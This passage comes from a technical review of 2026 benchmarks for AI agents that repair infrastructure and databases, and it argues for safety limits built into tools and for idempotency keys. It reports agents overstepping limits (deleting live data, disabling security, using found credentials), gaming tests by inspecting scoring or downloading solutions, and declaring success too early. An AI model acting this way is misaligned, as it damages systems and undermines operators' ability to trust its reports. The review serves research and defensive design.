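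These tests used Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Newer versions have since replaced all three, so the scores published in May probably understate what agents can do now. In *InfraBench*, Sonnet 4.6 completed 36.1% of attempts perfectly, while its successor, Sonnet 5, completed 63.9% in the same harness.

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite failure, a correct diagnosis followed by a wrong action. Its benchmark, R2Act, contains 302 incidents in a demonstration shop. For each incident, the model must name the faulty service and the type of fault, then write a repair plan with an operation, a target and any other details the operation needs. The five strongest models named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. When they got both the service and the fault type right, 39.5% to 62.0% of their plans were still invalid.

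Two-thirds of the invalid plans named the wrong operation. For example, a model might restart a service when it should have restored an earlier traffic rule. Another 30% named a plausible operation but were incomplete or badly formed. The models rarely chose the wrong target. None of the five models produced a valid plan for any DNS fault. Qi and colleagues note that the DNS plans often omitted the connection to be repaired, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their totals imply that at least half of these plans named the wrong operation.

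R2Act's strict scoring may overstate the problem. Qi and colleagues also ran one model's plans on a live cluster, and all 146 plans they had judged valid restored the service. But they counted a recovery only if they had already judged the plan valid, so the experiment does not show whether any rejected plan would also have worked. They created the faults with Chaos Mesh, a program that causes failures on purpose. Clark and colleagues object to such programs because the symptoms end only when the program stops, which leaves no real defect for an agent to repair.

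### Acting on the wrong thing

A change in the wrong place can break something that was working, whereas an incomplete repair leaves the existing fault in place. Fu and colleagues have records of what the agent changed in 439 trials where it made a forbidden change. In 261 of these, it altered a subsystem other than the faulty one. In 57 it moved the right setting beyond its permitted range, and in 51 it changed protected settings of the database server. The scoring rules were hidden and the instructions were brief, so agents may have broken some limits they could not have known about.

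*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when an instruction leaves out its limits. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 routine tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release, each written in 32 ways. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the object, and whether the operation affects a contained system or a shared one. The system and the correct action stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

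In runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the model and harness. Agents often took no action, so the range over all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%, although Fu and colleagues quote the higher range as a share of all runs. Both ranges depend on how many vague wordings the researchers included, so neither predicts how often an agent would overstep in ordinary use.

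Of the runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were correct and stayed within scope when the instruction named a unique object, but only 8.6% were when it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". Given such a phrase, agents usually picked a plausible candidate instead of asking which object the user meant. The possible damage made almost no difference to how often they acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or production ones.

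How often agents exceeded the permitted scope also depended on the kind of system. They did so in at most 38% of runs when the task concerned a single object, such as a file or a branch, but in 59.8% for deployment and traffic settings and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring settings, where one change can affect many services. These are the settings that an agent repairing a live system most often needs. Ji and colleagues used small or older models and turned off all requests for confirmation, so newer agents under supervision should do better, but nobody has yet repeated the test with them.

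Serious shortcuts were rare in *InfraBench*. Gao and colleagues flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands as risky, and 22 of those were attempts to inspect the test's scoring. The other five included deleting live copies of data to make a database server rejoin its cluster, and switching off a security system on seven machines to get around one faulty rule. The count of 27 is a minimum, because the review did not establish that the other commands were safe.

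Agents caused some damage while only investigating. In one *InfraBench* task, the agent must recover a database from its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes that have not yet reached the main database. Opening the database before copying the log can destroy the evidence, and agents in 13 of the 18 pairings did this at least once. Limiting agents to read tools would not have prevented this if the operator had classed "open the database" as a read tool.

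### Agents and human database administrators

Most of these benchmarks compare agents only with one another. DBA-Bench, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues published in July 2026, also compares them with human database administrators. According to Fu and colleagues, the administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes DBA-Bench as a set of 106 faults in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with penalties for unsafe actions and one run per fault. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) counts 241 cases in DBA-Bench, on two database systems, so the benchmark may have grown. The 75-point gap is far too large to be an accident of single runs, but it was measured between particular people and particular agents, and it depends on the time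 and tools each side had. It also dates from the middle of a year in which models improved quickly.

Zhao and colleagues report newer scores, from November, but no human comparison. On 454 database faults, the best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24 out of 100, and most agents scored below 45. The score combines the quality of the repair with the quality of the written report, so it can't be compared with the 17.9%. Zhao and colleagues also chose cases that an earlier agent had found difficult. Database repair remains hard for current agents, but there is no up-to-date measure of how far they trail a competent administrator.

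### What better models may cure

Better models repair more faults when the harness stays the same. In *InfraBench*, the average score in Claude Code rose from 52.6% with Sonnet 4.6 to 89.2% with Fable 5. In *Incident-Arena*, Claude Opus 5 passed 35.7% of trials and Opus 5.5 passed 54.0%.

Newer models may not improve equally at avoiding every kind of failure. Fu and colleagues also assign each failure to a single class, and their percentages allow a rough comparison. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, failures classed as forbidden changes fell by half, from about 64 to 32, while those classed as declaring success too early fell only from about 56 to 51. The comparison is imperfect because a trial that no longer fails for one reason can move into the next class. OpenAI's models do not show the same pattern, as GPT-6 Astra declared success too early less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Better models can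 therefore make this mistake less often, but it still accounted for about a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's failures.

Other comparisons keep the model and change the harness, the program around it. With Sonnet 4.6, background noise reduced Stratus's repair rate by 17 percentage points and left Claude Code's almost unchanged. Ji and colleagues found that a small OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in another. They suspect this is because the first harness offers asking as an explicit action, though they did not test this. The harness made much less difference to how often Claude Haiku 4.5 asked.

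Kaya and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the model from that of the database system. They ran small models on nine database systems, with tasks that invited mistakes such as deleting the wrong data. With the databases' standard settings, the share of trials that permanently destroyed protected data ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models and from zero to 15% across database systems. Apache Cassandra lost no protected data permanently, because by default it copies a table before deleting it. The choice of system mattered about as much as the choice of model, at least among models far weaker than the leading ones.

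Restricting the agents' permissions helped only where the restriction covered the harmful action. It prevented the loss of original records on two systems but hardly changed it on four others, where agents could still delete individual rows. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, an agent read and used an administrator's password that the researchers had left in a table, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had found.

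These results suggest that finding an unfamiliar cause, recognising that there are two faults and choosing the right kind of repair depend mainly on the model, so newer models should do them better. Incomplete plans are easier to prevent in the tool. A repair tool whose schema requires the connection name would have rejected many of the invalid DNS plans in R2Act and reported the missing field to the model. A tool can also require an exact identifier instead of "the old one" and reject a pool size above the permitted maximum.

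Premature declarations and repairs that do not last fall in between. A better model may remember to check whether a change will survive a restart, but a tool can make the change permanent in the first place. In the booking example, the rollback tool could also return the number of waiting requests over several minutes instead of "accepted", which would give the agent the evidence that many agents in *Incident-Arena* failed to collect. None of these studies compared such a tool with a plainer one using the same model and faults, so how much it would help is unknown.

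### From test clusters to real operations

An agent with a pass rate of 64.3% might fix a larger or smaller share of a company's incidents. Ordinary incidents may be easier, because Fu and colleagues designed their tasks to expose weaknesses in the leading models. Many ordinary incidents also repeat faults that engineers have documented and could describe to the agent. But real systems are much larger, which may make them harder to repair. The chat service in *Incident-Arena* runs on a single rented machine, whereas United Airlines runs some 20,000 small cloud programs. No published study has measured which effect is greater.

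The tests are also short. Three minutes of traffic and a restart can reveal a repair that fails immediately, but not a slow memory leak or a setting that causes trouble only on the busiest day of the month. The agents usually had no colleagues to consult and no engineer to approve changes, so the tests are more useful for studying agents that act by themselves than for evaluating the products cloud companies now sell, in which an engineer approves the agent's actions.

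Every task in *Incident-Arena* and every problem in SREGym contains a real fault. In production, alarms can be false, and the right response is then to change nothing. An agent that always finds something to repair could score well on these benchmarks and still harm a healthy system.

Agents can also exploit the test itself. In *InfraBench*, one pairing ran the scoring program during a task and another downloaded the published solution. In an early version of *Incident-Arena*, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the part of the cluster that graded its work. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a badly built task, which they have since corrected. They used four models to look for similar behaviour in the final trials. One flagged 15% of the trials that all four had scored and another flagged 68%, so the effect of such behaviour on the scores is unclear.

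These tests include almost no physical plant. The nearest case is the *InfraBench* task in which the agent remotely restores a server's power. Nearly every pairing succeeded, but a server that fails to start can be switched on again, unlike a damaged transformer.

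## What limits should be built into a tool?

Built-in limits could have stopped many of the errors in these tests, such as increasing the size of a connection pool too much. These limits are part of the tool contract, the tool's guarantees about its inputs, the conditions under which it acts, its effects, its errors and whether a caller can safely repeat a call.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

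Many operators put their limits in the agent's prompt, for example "never delete production data". The instruction makes a forbidden call less likely, but nothing compares the call with the instruction before the harness runs it. If the chance of a forbidden call is $p$ per task and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ tasks is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a forbidden call on each task has a 63% chance of making at least one over a thousand tasks. A check in code examines the call itself, so if the check is correct and cannot be bypassed, forbidden calls have no effect, however often the model makes them.

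*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break rules they have read. It used simulated workplaces in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, such as by paying an invoice that lacked a signature. Across 12 open models, agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it and in 32.2% when it was in an internal document. Telling the agents to keep going until the task was done, and sending them back when they stopped, raised the rates to 8.5% and 43.6%. The agents had seldom missed the rule, since in 98.3% of the violations of document rules the text had been displayed before the agent first used a work tool.

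These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary work, because the agents could comply only by leaving the task unfinished, and because the models differed widely. When told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke rules written in documents in 1.0% of runs, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 89.7%. But operators usually keep their rules in internal documents and often tell agents to finish the job.

Better models reduce violations but do not eliminate them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20% on a customer-service benchmark. Newer models may do better still. More reasoning does not reliably prevent violations, at least of limits on the number of tool calls. Models often exceed these limits in *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints. With its reasoning mode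 on, GPT-5.1 exceeded the limits for particular tools less often but exceeded the overall limit more often.

Engineers have met the same problem outside benchmarks. In *Designing Agentic AI Systems for Subsurface Workflows*, Ajibade describes building an agent to interpret well logs (measurements of the rock along a borehole). The agent sometimes kept calculating after it had finished the work, despite explicit instructions to stop, so Ajibade moved the stopping rule into code.

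Code cannot enforce every rule. Hong and colleagues judged that it could enforce 93 of 126 rules (74%) from three benchmarks for agents that handle customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a passenger has not already taken a flight before cancelling it. The 33 rules that code could not enforce bore on things like tone, invented information and common sense. The share could differ for infrastructure, which none of the benchmarks covers. Another limitation is that a language model wrote the medical rules.

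### Narrow commands and scoped credentials

The broadest tool an operator can give an agent is a shell, which runs any text command. It can restart a service or erase a disk, depending on the command. A narrower tool such as `restart_service` accepts only a service name from a fixed list. The model may still pick the wrong service, but a wrong argument can't turn a restart into a deletion.

Restricting one tool gives no protection if the agent can do the same thing with another. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes how developers at a technology company blocked direct file deletion and then found that the agent could still delete files through the shell. *CARE* (2026) describes a program that lets the agent use a shell but checks each command before it runs. The program analyses the command's syntax, meaning and affected file paths, and consults a language model in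 selected cases. The agent keeps the flexibility of a shell, but some checks still depend on a model.

Credentials limit which systems a command can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, each caller gets only the access its task requires. This reduces the blast radius, which is the most damage a single action or credential could do. For example, a token that works only for one service in the test environment and expires after an hour stops an otherwise correct command from running on the wrong system. The PocketOS token, by contrast, gave access to the whole account.

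A narrow token helps only if the agent can't find a broader one, so operators also need to remove stray credentials from the files and tables the agent can read. The harness can hold the agent's credential and attach it to each call, so it never enters the model's context.

An operator can also hide tools from the model. The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), lets a server limit its list to the tools that the caller's credentials permit. *Concordat* (2026) tested a related idea on customer-service agents, withholding every write tool until the customer had confirmed the change. Under pressure from simulated customers, a standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku and 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1, while the restricted agent made none.

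The restriction made the agent do worse in some runs, though in fewer than the benchmark scores suggest. In 13 runs, only the standard agent passed. In 11 of these, the standard agent had made the change without confirmation, which the benchmark counted as a success, while the restricted agent had transferred the customer to a person.

### Checks at the moment of action

A precondition is a fact that must hold for a call to go ahead. It stops an action that was right when the agent planned it but has since become wrong. The AWS outage of October 2025 began with such an action. A tool can prevent this by comparing versions at the moment of writing. If $v$ is the version of the record that the agent read and $v_{\text{live}}(t_1)$ is the version in force when the tool writes, the tool makes the change only if

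$$v = v_{\text{live}}(t_1).$$

The comparison and the change must form one indivisible operation, because otherwise another program could alter the record between them.

Preconditions can also enforce the order of steps. In Ajibade's work, the formula for how much of the rock's pore space holds water requires the porosity. The agent sometimes skipped the porosity calculation, got "not a number" as its answer and reported success. Ajibade then blocked each calculation from running until its inputs existed. The rollback tool in the booking example could similarly block a return to an earlier version of the software if the database's structure has changed since that version last ran.

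Caps on quantity stop an agent from taking the right action in the wrong amount. A schema can set a fixed maximum for a connection pool, but the safe maximum often depends on how many connections other services are using. If a database accepts 500 connections and other services hold 380, a booking service can have at most 120. The tool therefore has to check the database's limit and the other services' current usage before it accepts a new pool size.

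Caps on rate limit how far a repeated mistake can spread. Suppose that a tool accepts $r$ calls an hour, that each call can do damage of at most $d$, and that people need $T$ hours to notice and stop the agent. Then

$$\text{total damage} \le r\,T\,d.$$

If a tool allows six removals an hour, an agent that mistakes healthy servers for faulty ones could remove three in half an hour. Without the cap, it could remove all of them. The tool must count calls from all agents and sessions together, or an agent that restarts would get a new allowance.

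These checks also apply when misleading text causes a wrong call. Outsiders can write some of the text in tickets and alarms, and that text may lead a model to make a well-formed call on the wrong target. The tool examines the arguments, the credential and the state of the system, so it refuses any call that breaks a limit, whatever prompted it. For the same reason, it will accept a harmful call that stays within every limit.

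### Dry runs and two-step changes

In a dry run, a tool performs all its checks and reports what would change, without changing anything. This can reveal that a valid call has an effect the agent did not expect, such as deleting the backups along with a volume. It can also expose individually harmless calls that are wrong in combination. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. It books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, and both calls succeed. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the agent had asked for both prices before buying anything, it would have seen that the total was €1,600.

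A tool can't preview every outcome. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent can't learn how someone will react to an offer without sending it. Likewise, an operator may not know whether an old server will start again until somebody restarts it.

A two-step change separates proposing from committing. The proposing tool records the exact change and returns an identifier for the plan. The committing tool accepts only that identifier, so the model can't alter the target between the check and the action. It also tests the preconditions again before acting, because the system may have changed since the first check. A policy program or a person can reject the plan between the two calls. The extra call and the delay are easier to justify for a deletion than for a routine restart.

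### Redesigning a "delete volume" tool

A hypothetical tool called `delete_volume` takes a volume's identifier, deletes the volume immediately and returns "ok". The redesign below, also invented for illustration, replaces it with `propose_volume_deletion`, which has four fields, and `commit_volume_deletion`, which has one.

| Field of the proposal | What the tool accepts | What it refuses | Error it stops |
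|---|---|---|---|
| `volume_id` | One exact identifier | Names, patterns and lists | Guessing between similar volumes, or deleting several at once |
| `environment` | Only `staging` | A volume that the platform's own records place elsewhere | Mistaking live data for test data |
| `version` | The version number the agent last read | A volume that has changed since then | Acting on old information |
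| `backup_id` | A complete backup less than a day old, stored elsewhere | A missing, old or incomplete backup, or one inside the volume | Deleting the only copy |

The tool also rejects the proposal if a running service is using the volume, or if the agent's credential has already been used to delete a volume in the past hour. It has no `force` field that would skip these checks, and no field for a credential.

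Suppose that an agent wrongly believes that volume `vol-7f3` belongs to the test system. Following MCP's format for errors, the tool returns:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Refused: vol-7f3 is in production, not staging. No data changed. This tool cannot delete production volumes. Stop and report the mismatch to the volume's owner."
  }],
  "isError": true
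}
```

The refusal message tells the model which belief was wrong, whether anything changed and what it may do next, but doesn't suggest a way around the limit. Models usually heed such refusals. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested a system that blocks a call and returns a warning, and found that models repeated the same call no more than 4.08% of the time for any kind of rule. That figure doesn't include attempts to get the same effect by other means.

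Lee and colleagues found that agents look for other means when the normal path fails. The most common route to a violation, in 52 of the 178 they examined, was an emergency option. The conditions for using it were written in a document, but the tool did not enforce them. A tool with an emergency option should therefore check those conditions itself, for example by looking up whether an incident is open.

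If the proposal passes, the tool returns the volume's name, size, last write time and backup, with a `plan_id` that expires in ten minutes. The agent can compare these details with its task before sending the `plan_id` to the committing tool. That tool repeats the checks, takes the volume out of use and schedules the deletion for 48 hours later. It then returns the status `scheduled` and the deadline for an operator to restore the volume. If the agent sends the same `plan_id` again, the tool returns the same result without starting a second deletion.

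This tool would have checked the PocketOS agent's guess about the environment against the platform's records. It wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong test volume if that volume was idle and backed up, but people would have two days to notice the mistake.

### What MCP's labels can express

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives tool suppliers four optional labels for describing a tool's behaviour. Its *Class ToolAnnotations* defines the labels and the value that a client, the program that calls the tool, should assume when one is missing.

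| Label | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | Possible use by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the request for confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, as well as add | True | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, as web search does | True | Treat the output with caution |

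The assumed values are cautious, but a false label overrides them. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's list of changes for that version includes none to the four labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

In a post from March, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguish hints from contracts. A hint helps a program decide, for instance, whether to ask for confirmation, and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If safety depends on a statement being true, they recommend enforcing it in the authorisation system or the software that runs the tool. The protocol's specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but whoever writes the server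 must set the limits.

Even truthful labels leave out most of a tool contract. The original `delete_volume` and the redesigned committing tool would have identical labels: not read-only, destructive, idempotent and closed-world. "Idempotent" is accurate for both, because deleting a volume twice removes no more than deleting it once, but it might reassure someone choosing a tool. The labels can't show that one tool deletes immediately and the other after 48 hours, or that only one requires a backup. They also can't describe preconditions, caps, dry runs or a way to undo the change. Suppliers can put this information in a tool's schema or description, but a client then has to interpret it separately for each tool.

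Many suppliers don't use the labels at all. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in MCP's official registry. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and put all four labels on each. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% had no labels. The label for destructive tools applies only to tools that can change something, and just 12.9% of all the tools both met that condition and included the label. They didn't call any of the tools, so their count doesn't show whether the tools behave as suppliers declared.

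### A control room where the model only chooses

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for transmission grid operators that combines several of these limits. The assistant works on a digital twin, a computer model of the Greek transmission network that uses measurements from the real one.

The model can only request one of nine tools or give a final answer. A fixed program checks each request against the list of tools and its arguments against a schema. It discards repeated calls and holds calls with side effects until an operator approves them. Each approval covers one call with exactly those arguments and expires after five minutes. After five steps, the program forces a final answer.

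Conventional software does all the calculations, and the model is not allowed to write numbers into its answers. The model receives each result as a labelled fact, such as F1 for the day's highest load, and refers to it by its label. The program then inserts the value, unit and time. If the model writes a figure itself, the program withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead.

Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times with each of four models, which makes 1,416 runs. None of these runs used an unlisted tool, exceeded the step limit or carried out a side effect without approval, and every number in an answer came from the calculations. When $n$ runs contain no violation, the lowest compliance rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

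$$0.05^{1/n},$$

which is about 99.8% for 1,416 runs. That figure applies to this set of tasks and should not be read as a forecast for a working control room. Ordinary code enforces the rules, so the runs are best understood as a test for faults in that code.

Mylonas and colleagues also switched off one check at a time:

- Without argument checks, 18 of 36 malformed requests went through to execution.
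- Without the approval gate, all 45 calls that needed approval ran without it.
- Without the step limit, 33 of 78 runs went past five steps, and one made 14 calls.
- Without the list of permitted tools, all nine attempts to call unlisted tools got past the check, and they failed only because no such tools existed.

The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with about two seconds for the whole answer.

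The limits did not stop the model from choosing the wrong tool or arguments, which it did in 11 of 310 ordinary runs in a longer series with the main model. In one run, it retrieved the generation forecast when the operator had asked for the demand forecast. Every check passed because the request was well formed and the number was real. An operator could still notice the mistake, because each answer shows its source.

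None of the nine tools operates grid equipment. The three that need approval start either a simulation of a line failure or a new forecast. The experiment therefore shows that such limits work and take little time, but it provides no evidence about switching real lines.

### Repairs that nobody foresaw

Narrow tools allow only the repairs that someone anticipated, and the worst outages are often new. In the AWS outage of October 2025, for example, engineers had to improvise, and an agent restricted to restarts and rollbacks could have done little. Limits also hinder familiar work. When Mylonas and colleagues cut the step limit from five to three, the model completed 79.2% of multi-step tasks, down from 87.5%.

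Hong and colleagues found no such loss when they enforced their rules in code. Agents completed as many tasks as before or more, possibly because a refusal prompted them to correct a mistake they would otherwise have left. But the correct actions in those tasks were known in advance, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would perform in a new kind of outage.

Graded access can keep some of the flexibility. For each level of autonomy, Bilal and colleagues would specify the tools and gates, the evidence an agent must collect, the limits on execution, and the duties to introduce changes gradually and reverse them if necessary. An agent could have broad read access and narrow write tools for known faults. It could also have a full shell in an isolated copy of the system to work out and test an unfamiliar repair. An engineer would then decide whether to run that repair in production, or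 give the agent a broader, short-lived credential for that incident only.

Testing an improvised repair on a copy of the system and having engineers review it takes time while a service is down, and the copy may not reproduce a fault that appears only under real traffic. The delay matters less in a long outage such as the one at AWS, where half an hour of review would have been a small part of the total. If engineers keep approving the same repair, they can build a narrow tool for it, with its own preconditions and caps.

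## What should happen when a tool call times out or only partly succeeds?

Even a tool that enforces all of its limits can leave the agent unsure whether an action took place. Tool calls usually cross a network, where either the request or the reply can get lost. After a timeout, the agent knows only that no reply arrived in time. The action may never have started, may have finished, or may still be pending.

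Suppose the agent asks a deployment tool to install version 4.2 of the booking service, and the harness stops waiting after 30 seconds. The agent then lists recent deployments to find out what happened.

| Time | The request never arrived | It ran, but the reply got lost | It is still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The network drops the request | The deployment starts | The request waits in a queue |
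| 30 s | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| 35 s | The list shows nothing | The list shows the deployment | The list shows nothing |
| 40 s | The agent correctly sends it again | The agent correctly moves on | The agent sends it again, and a deployment starts |
| 90 s | Nothing more happens | Nothing more happens | The first request arrives and starts a second deployment |

In the third case, a sensible check leads to a second deployment, which restarts the service again while customers are using it. If an engineer has installed version 4.3 in the meantime, the delayed request replaces it with version 4.2, much as AWS's slow Enactor overwrote a newer plan with an older one.

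In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov list three unsafe reactions to an unknown outcome. Repeating the call may perform the action twice, and assuming success may leave it undone. Compensating for the action, for example with a refund, may offset one that never happened.

### What agents do after a timeout

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents react to faults in tool calls. The test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and deployments. Agents carry out twelve kinds of task, such as installing a release in staging and then in production, with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. A program injects one of twelve faults into a chosen write. Some are ambiguous, such as a timeout or a general server error, and others are plain refusals, such as a rate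 limit. A ledger that the agent can't see records every effect, and ordinary code grades the episodes. Li ran nine models in four harnesses, one minimal and three that developers use in practice, for a total of 25,930 episodes.

When a write had run but its reply had timed out, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. The same six models created a duplicate in 56% of episodes when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

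Double delivery produces no error, so the agent has nothing to react to. Eight of the nine models had a rate of 74% or 75%, which suggests that the rate depended more on how many of the simulated tools lacked protection than on what the models did. The models differed more when the request was late, with rates from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7 among the strongest six. In one episode, GPT-6 Astra looked for the missing post, didn't find it, and asked a human operator instead of posting again.

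All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the write still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a listing that takes some time to show new entries. They waited for the documented delay, counting from the error, but the delay began only when the original request took effect, which was after the error.

The six strongest models duplicated more unprotected writes when they had an incomplete check than when they had none. They duplicated 28% to 31% of the writes they could look up afterwards and 13% of those they couldn't. When they had no way to check, they usually asked the operator.

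These rates apply to episodes in which Li caused a fault on purpose, so they don't measure how often real requests arrive late. The agents also had instructions to act exactly once. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate after late requests rose from 58% to 71% across six models, and most real instructions probably don't include it.

### Why checking is not enough

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of late requests in general. Suppose a deployment tool can't recognise a repeated request, and the first request is either lost for good or takes effect $\delta$ seconds after the timeout. If the agent always completes the task within $T$ seconds when the first request is lost, it can do so only by sending the request again.

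Let $\lambda$ be the time that an effect takes to appear in the listing. If

$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

every check gives the same answer in both situations until the agent has sent its second request. An agent that acts only on what it can observe must therefore send that request in both. In the second situation the delayed request then takes effect too, and the deployment runs twice.

If the service guarantees a maximum delay $\Delta$, the agent can wait $\Delta + \lambda$ seconds after the timeout before it checks. An empty listing then means that the request will never run. Li tested harnesses that wait this way. When late requests always took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent them, a harness that assumed a limit of 120 seconds got 99% of episodes right. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that assumed a limit of one hour got 84% right, and the average episode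 lasted 50 minutes.

Li's second proof concerns idempotency keys, which are labels that a caller sends with requests so that the service carries out each one at most once. The service stores the key with the result of the first request. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without carrying out the request again.

The agent can then repeat the request with the same key until it receives an answer. Because every copy carries that key, at most one takes effect, even if the network delays a copy or delivers it twice. Since the agent keeps trying until the service has answered, the request takes effect exactly once. In the deployment example, the request sent at 40 seconds starts the deployment, and the one that arrives at 90 seconds only returns the deployment's result.

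The proof assumes that the service still has the key when the last copy of the request arrives. Services don't keep keys forever, and the contract that *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses for its tests keeps them for 24 hours. Keys therefore also work only if the delay is limited, but a day is a much safer limit than two minutes, and the agent doesn't have to wait for it to pass.

In the original version of LIMBO, eleven kinds of write needed a key but only two accepted one, and the deployment tool was not one of the two. Li then added keys to all eleven and reran four models without changing anything else.

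| What happened to the write | Duplicates with the original tools | Duplicates with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the call timed out | 9% | 4% |
| It ran, but the service returned an error | 21% | 6% |
| It was still on its way at the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch ran | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Across all episodes with a fault, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of these episodes, with no prompting beyond the tools' descriptions. With the variable delays of up to two hours, the keys gave the right result in 92% of episodes, which lasted less than a minute on average.

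The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. None of the 432 late requests that agents retried with the original key produced a duplicate.

### Retries that the model never sees

Many client libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to send requests, repeat failed calls automatically. When Li added a layer that repeated a call up to three times after a timeout or server error, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

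The layer resent writes that had already run. The model received no error, only an ordinary success message afterward, so nothing prompted it to check. The agents still completed nearly all their tasks, with fewer tool calls and in less than half the simulated time, so an operator who measured only completion and speed would have preferred this arrangement.

Automatic retries are safe for reads and for writes with an idempotency key. For other writes, the harness should turn off automatic retries and tell the model that the outcome is unknown. The wording of that message also matters. When one of Li's harnesses told GPT-6 Sol that the harness would check before any repeated write, the model asked the operator less often. Its duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness, like the model, couldn't detect requests that were still in transit.

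### Who should create the key

The model can create the key itself, as it did in LIMBO, but it may not use the same key when it retries. Liu and colleagues gave models a timed-out call, its valid key and an unrelated, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried correctly in 10 of 40 decisions when they labelled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 when they labelled it "Alternative key string". Two other OpenAI models retried correctly every time under both labels.

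Agents that write code may be more likely to change idempotency keys, because they rewrite the whole block after an error. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a trial in which a 20-billion-parameter model often gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote its code, so the keys made no measurable difference to the harm it did. The trial had only 17 episodes and one weak model, but the paper also cites another experiment in which agents changed the key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

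A program can instead calculate the key from the content of the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives this formula:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{action type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{time period})$$

A hash turns any input into a short, practically unique code, so two identical calls in the same period get the same key. This protects against an accidental repeat but can also block a legitimate one, such as a second restart of the same server ten minutes after the first. If the period is short, a retry may fall into the next period and get a new key. A replacement agent with a different identifier would also get a new key.

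Trofimov and Novikov estimated this trade-off from recorded runs. Keys based on content would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. They would also have matched necessary writes in 30 episodes, because some tasks require the same call twice.

The harness is a better place to create the key. It can generate a key when the model first requests an action, save it, and attach it to every retry. The harness still has to determine whether a new request from the model is a retry or a new action. After a timeout, it can refuse an identical call until the outcome of the first one is known.

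Some tools don't need an idempotency key. A tool that sets the installed version to 4.2 has the same result however many times it runs, but one that starts a deployment can start another each time. A precondition can also block a repeat. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) compared three operations after a lost or delayed reply, using simple programs with no protection against repeats. The programs duplicated every new alert and every ticket update, but they never duplicated a status change that required a particular earlier status, because the first request had already changed that status and the second failed. A deployment tool that requires version 4.1 to be running would block a late copy of the request in the same way.

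### When only part of the work is done

A call that changes several things can fail halfway, and an agent that starts over repeats the first half. An ordinary mistake in the agent's code is enough to cause this, whereas a lost reply requires a network fault.

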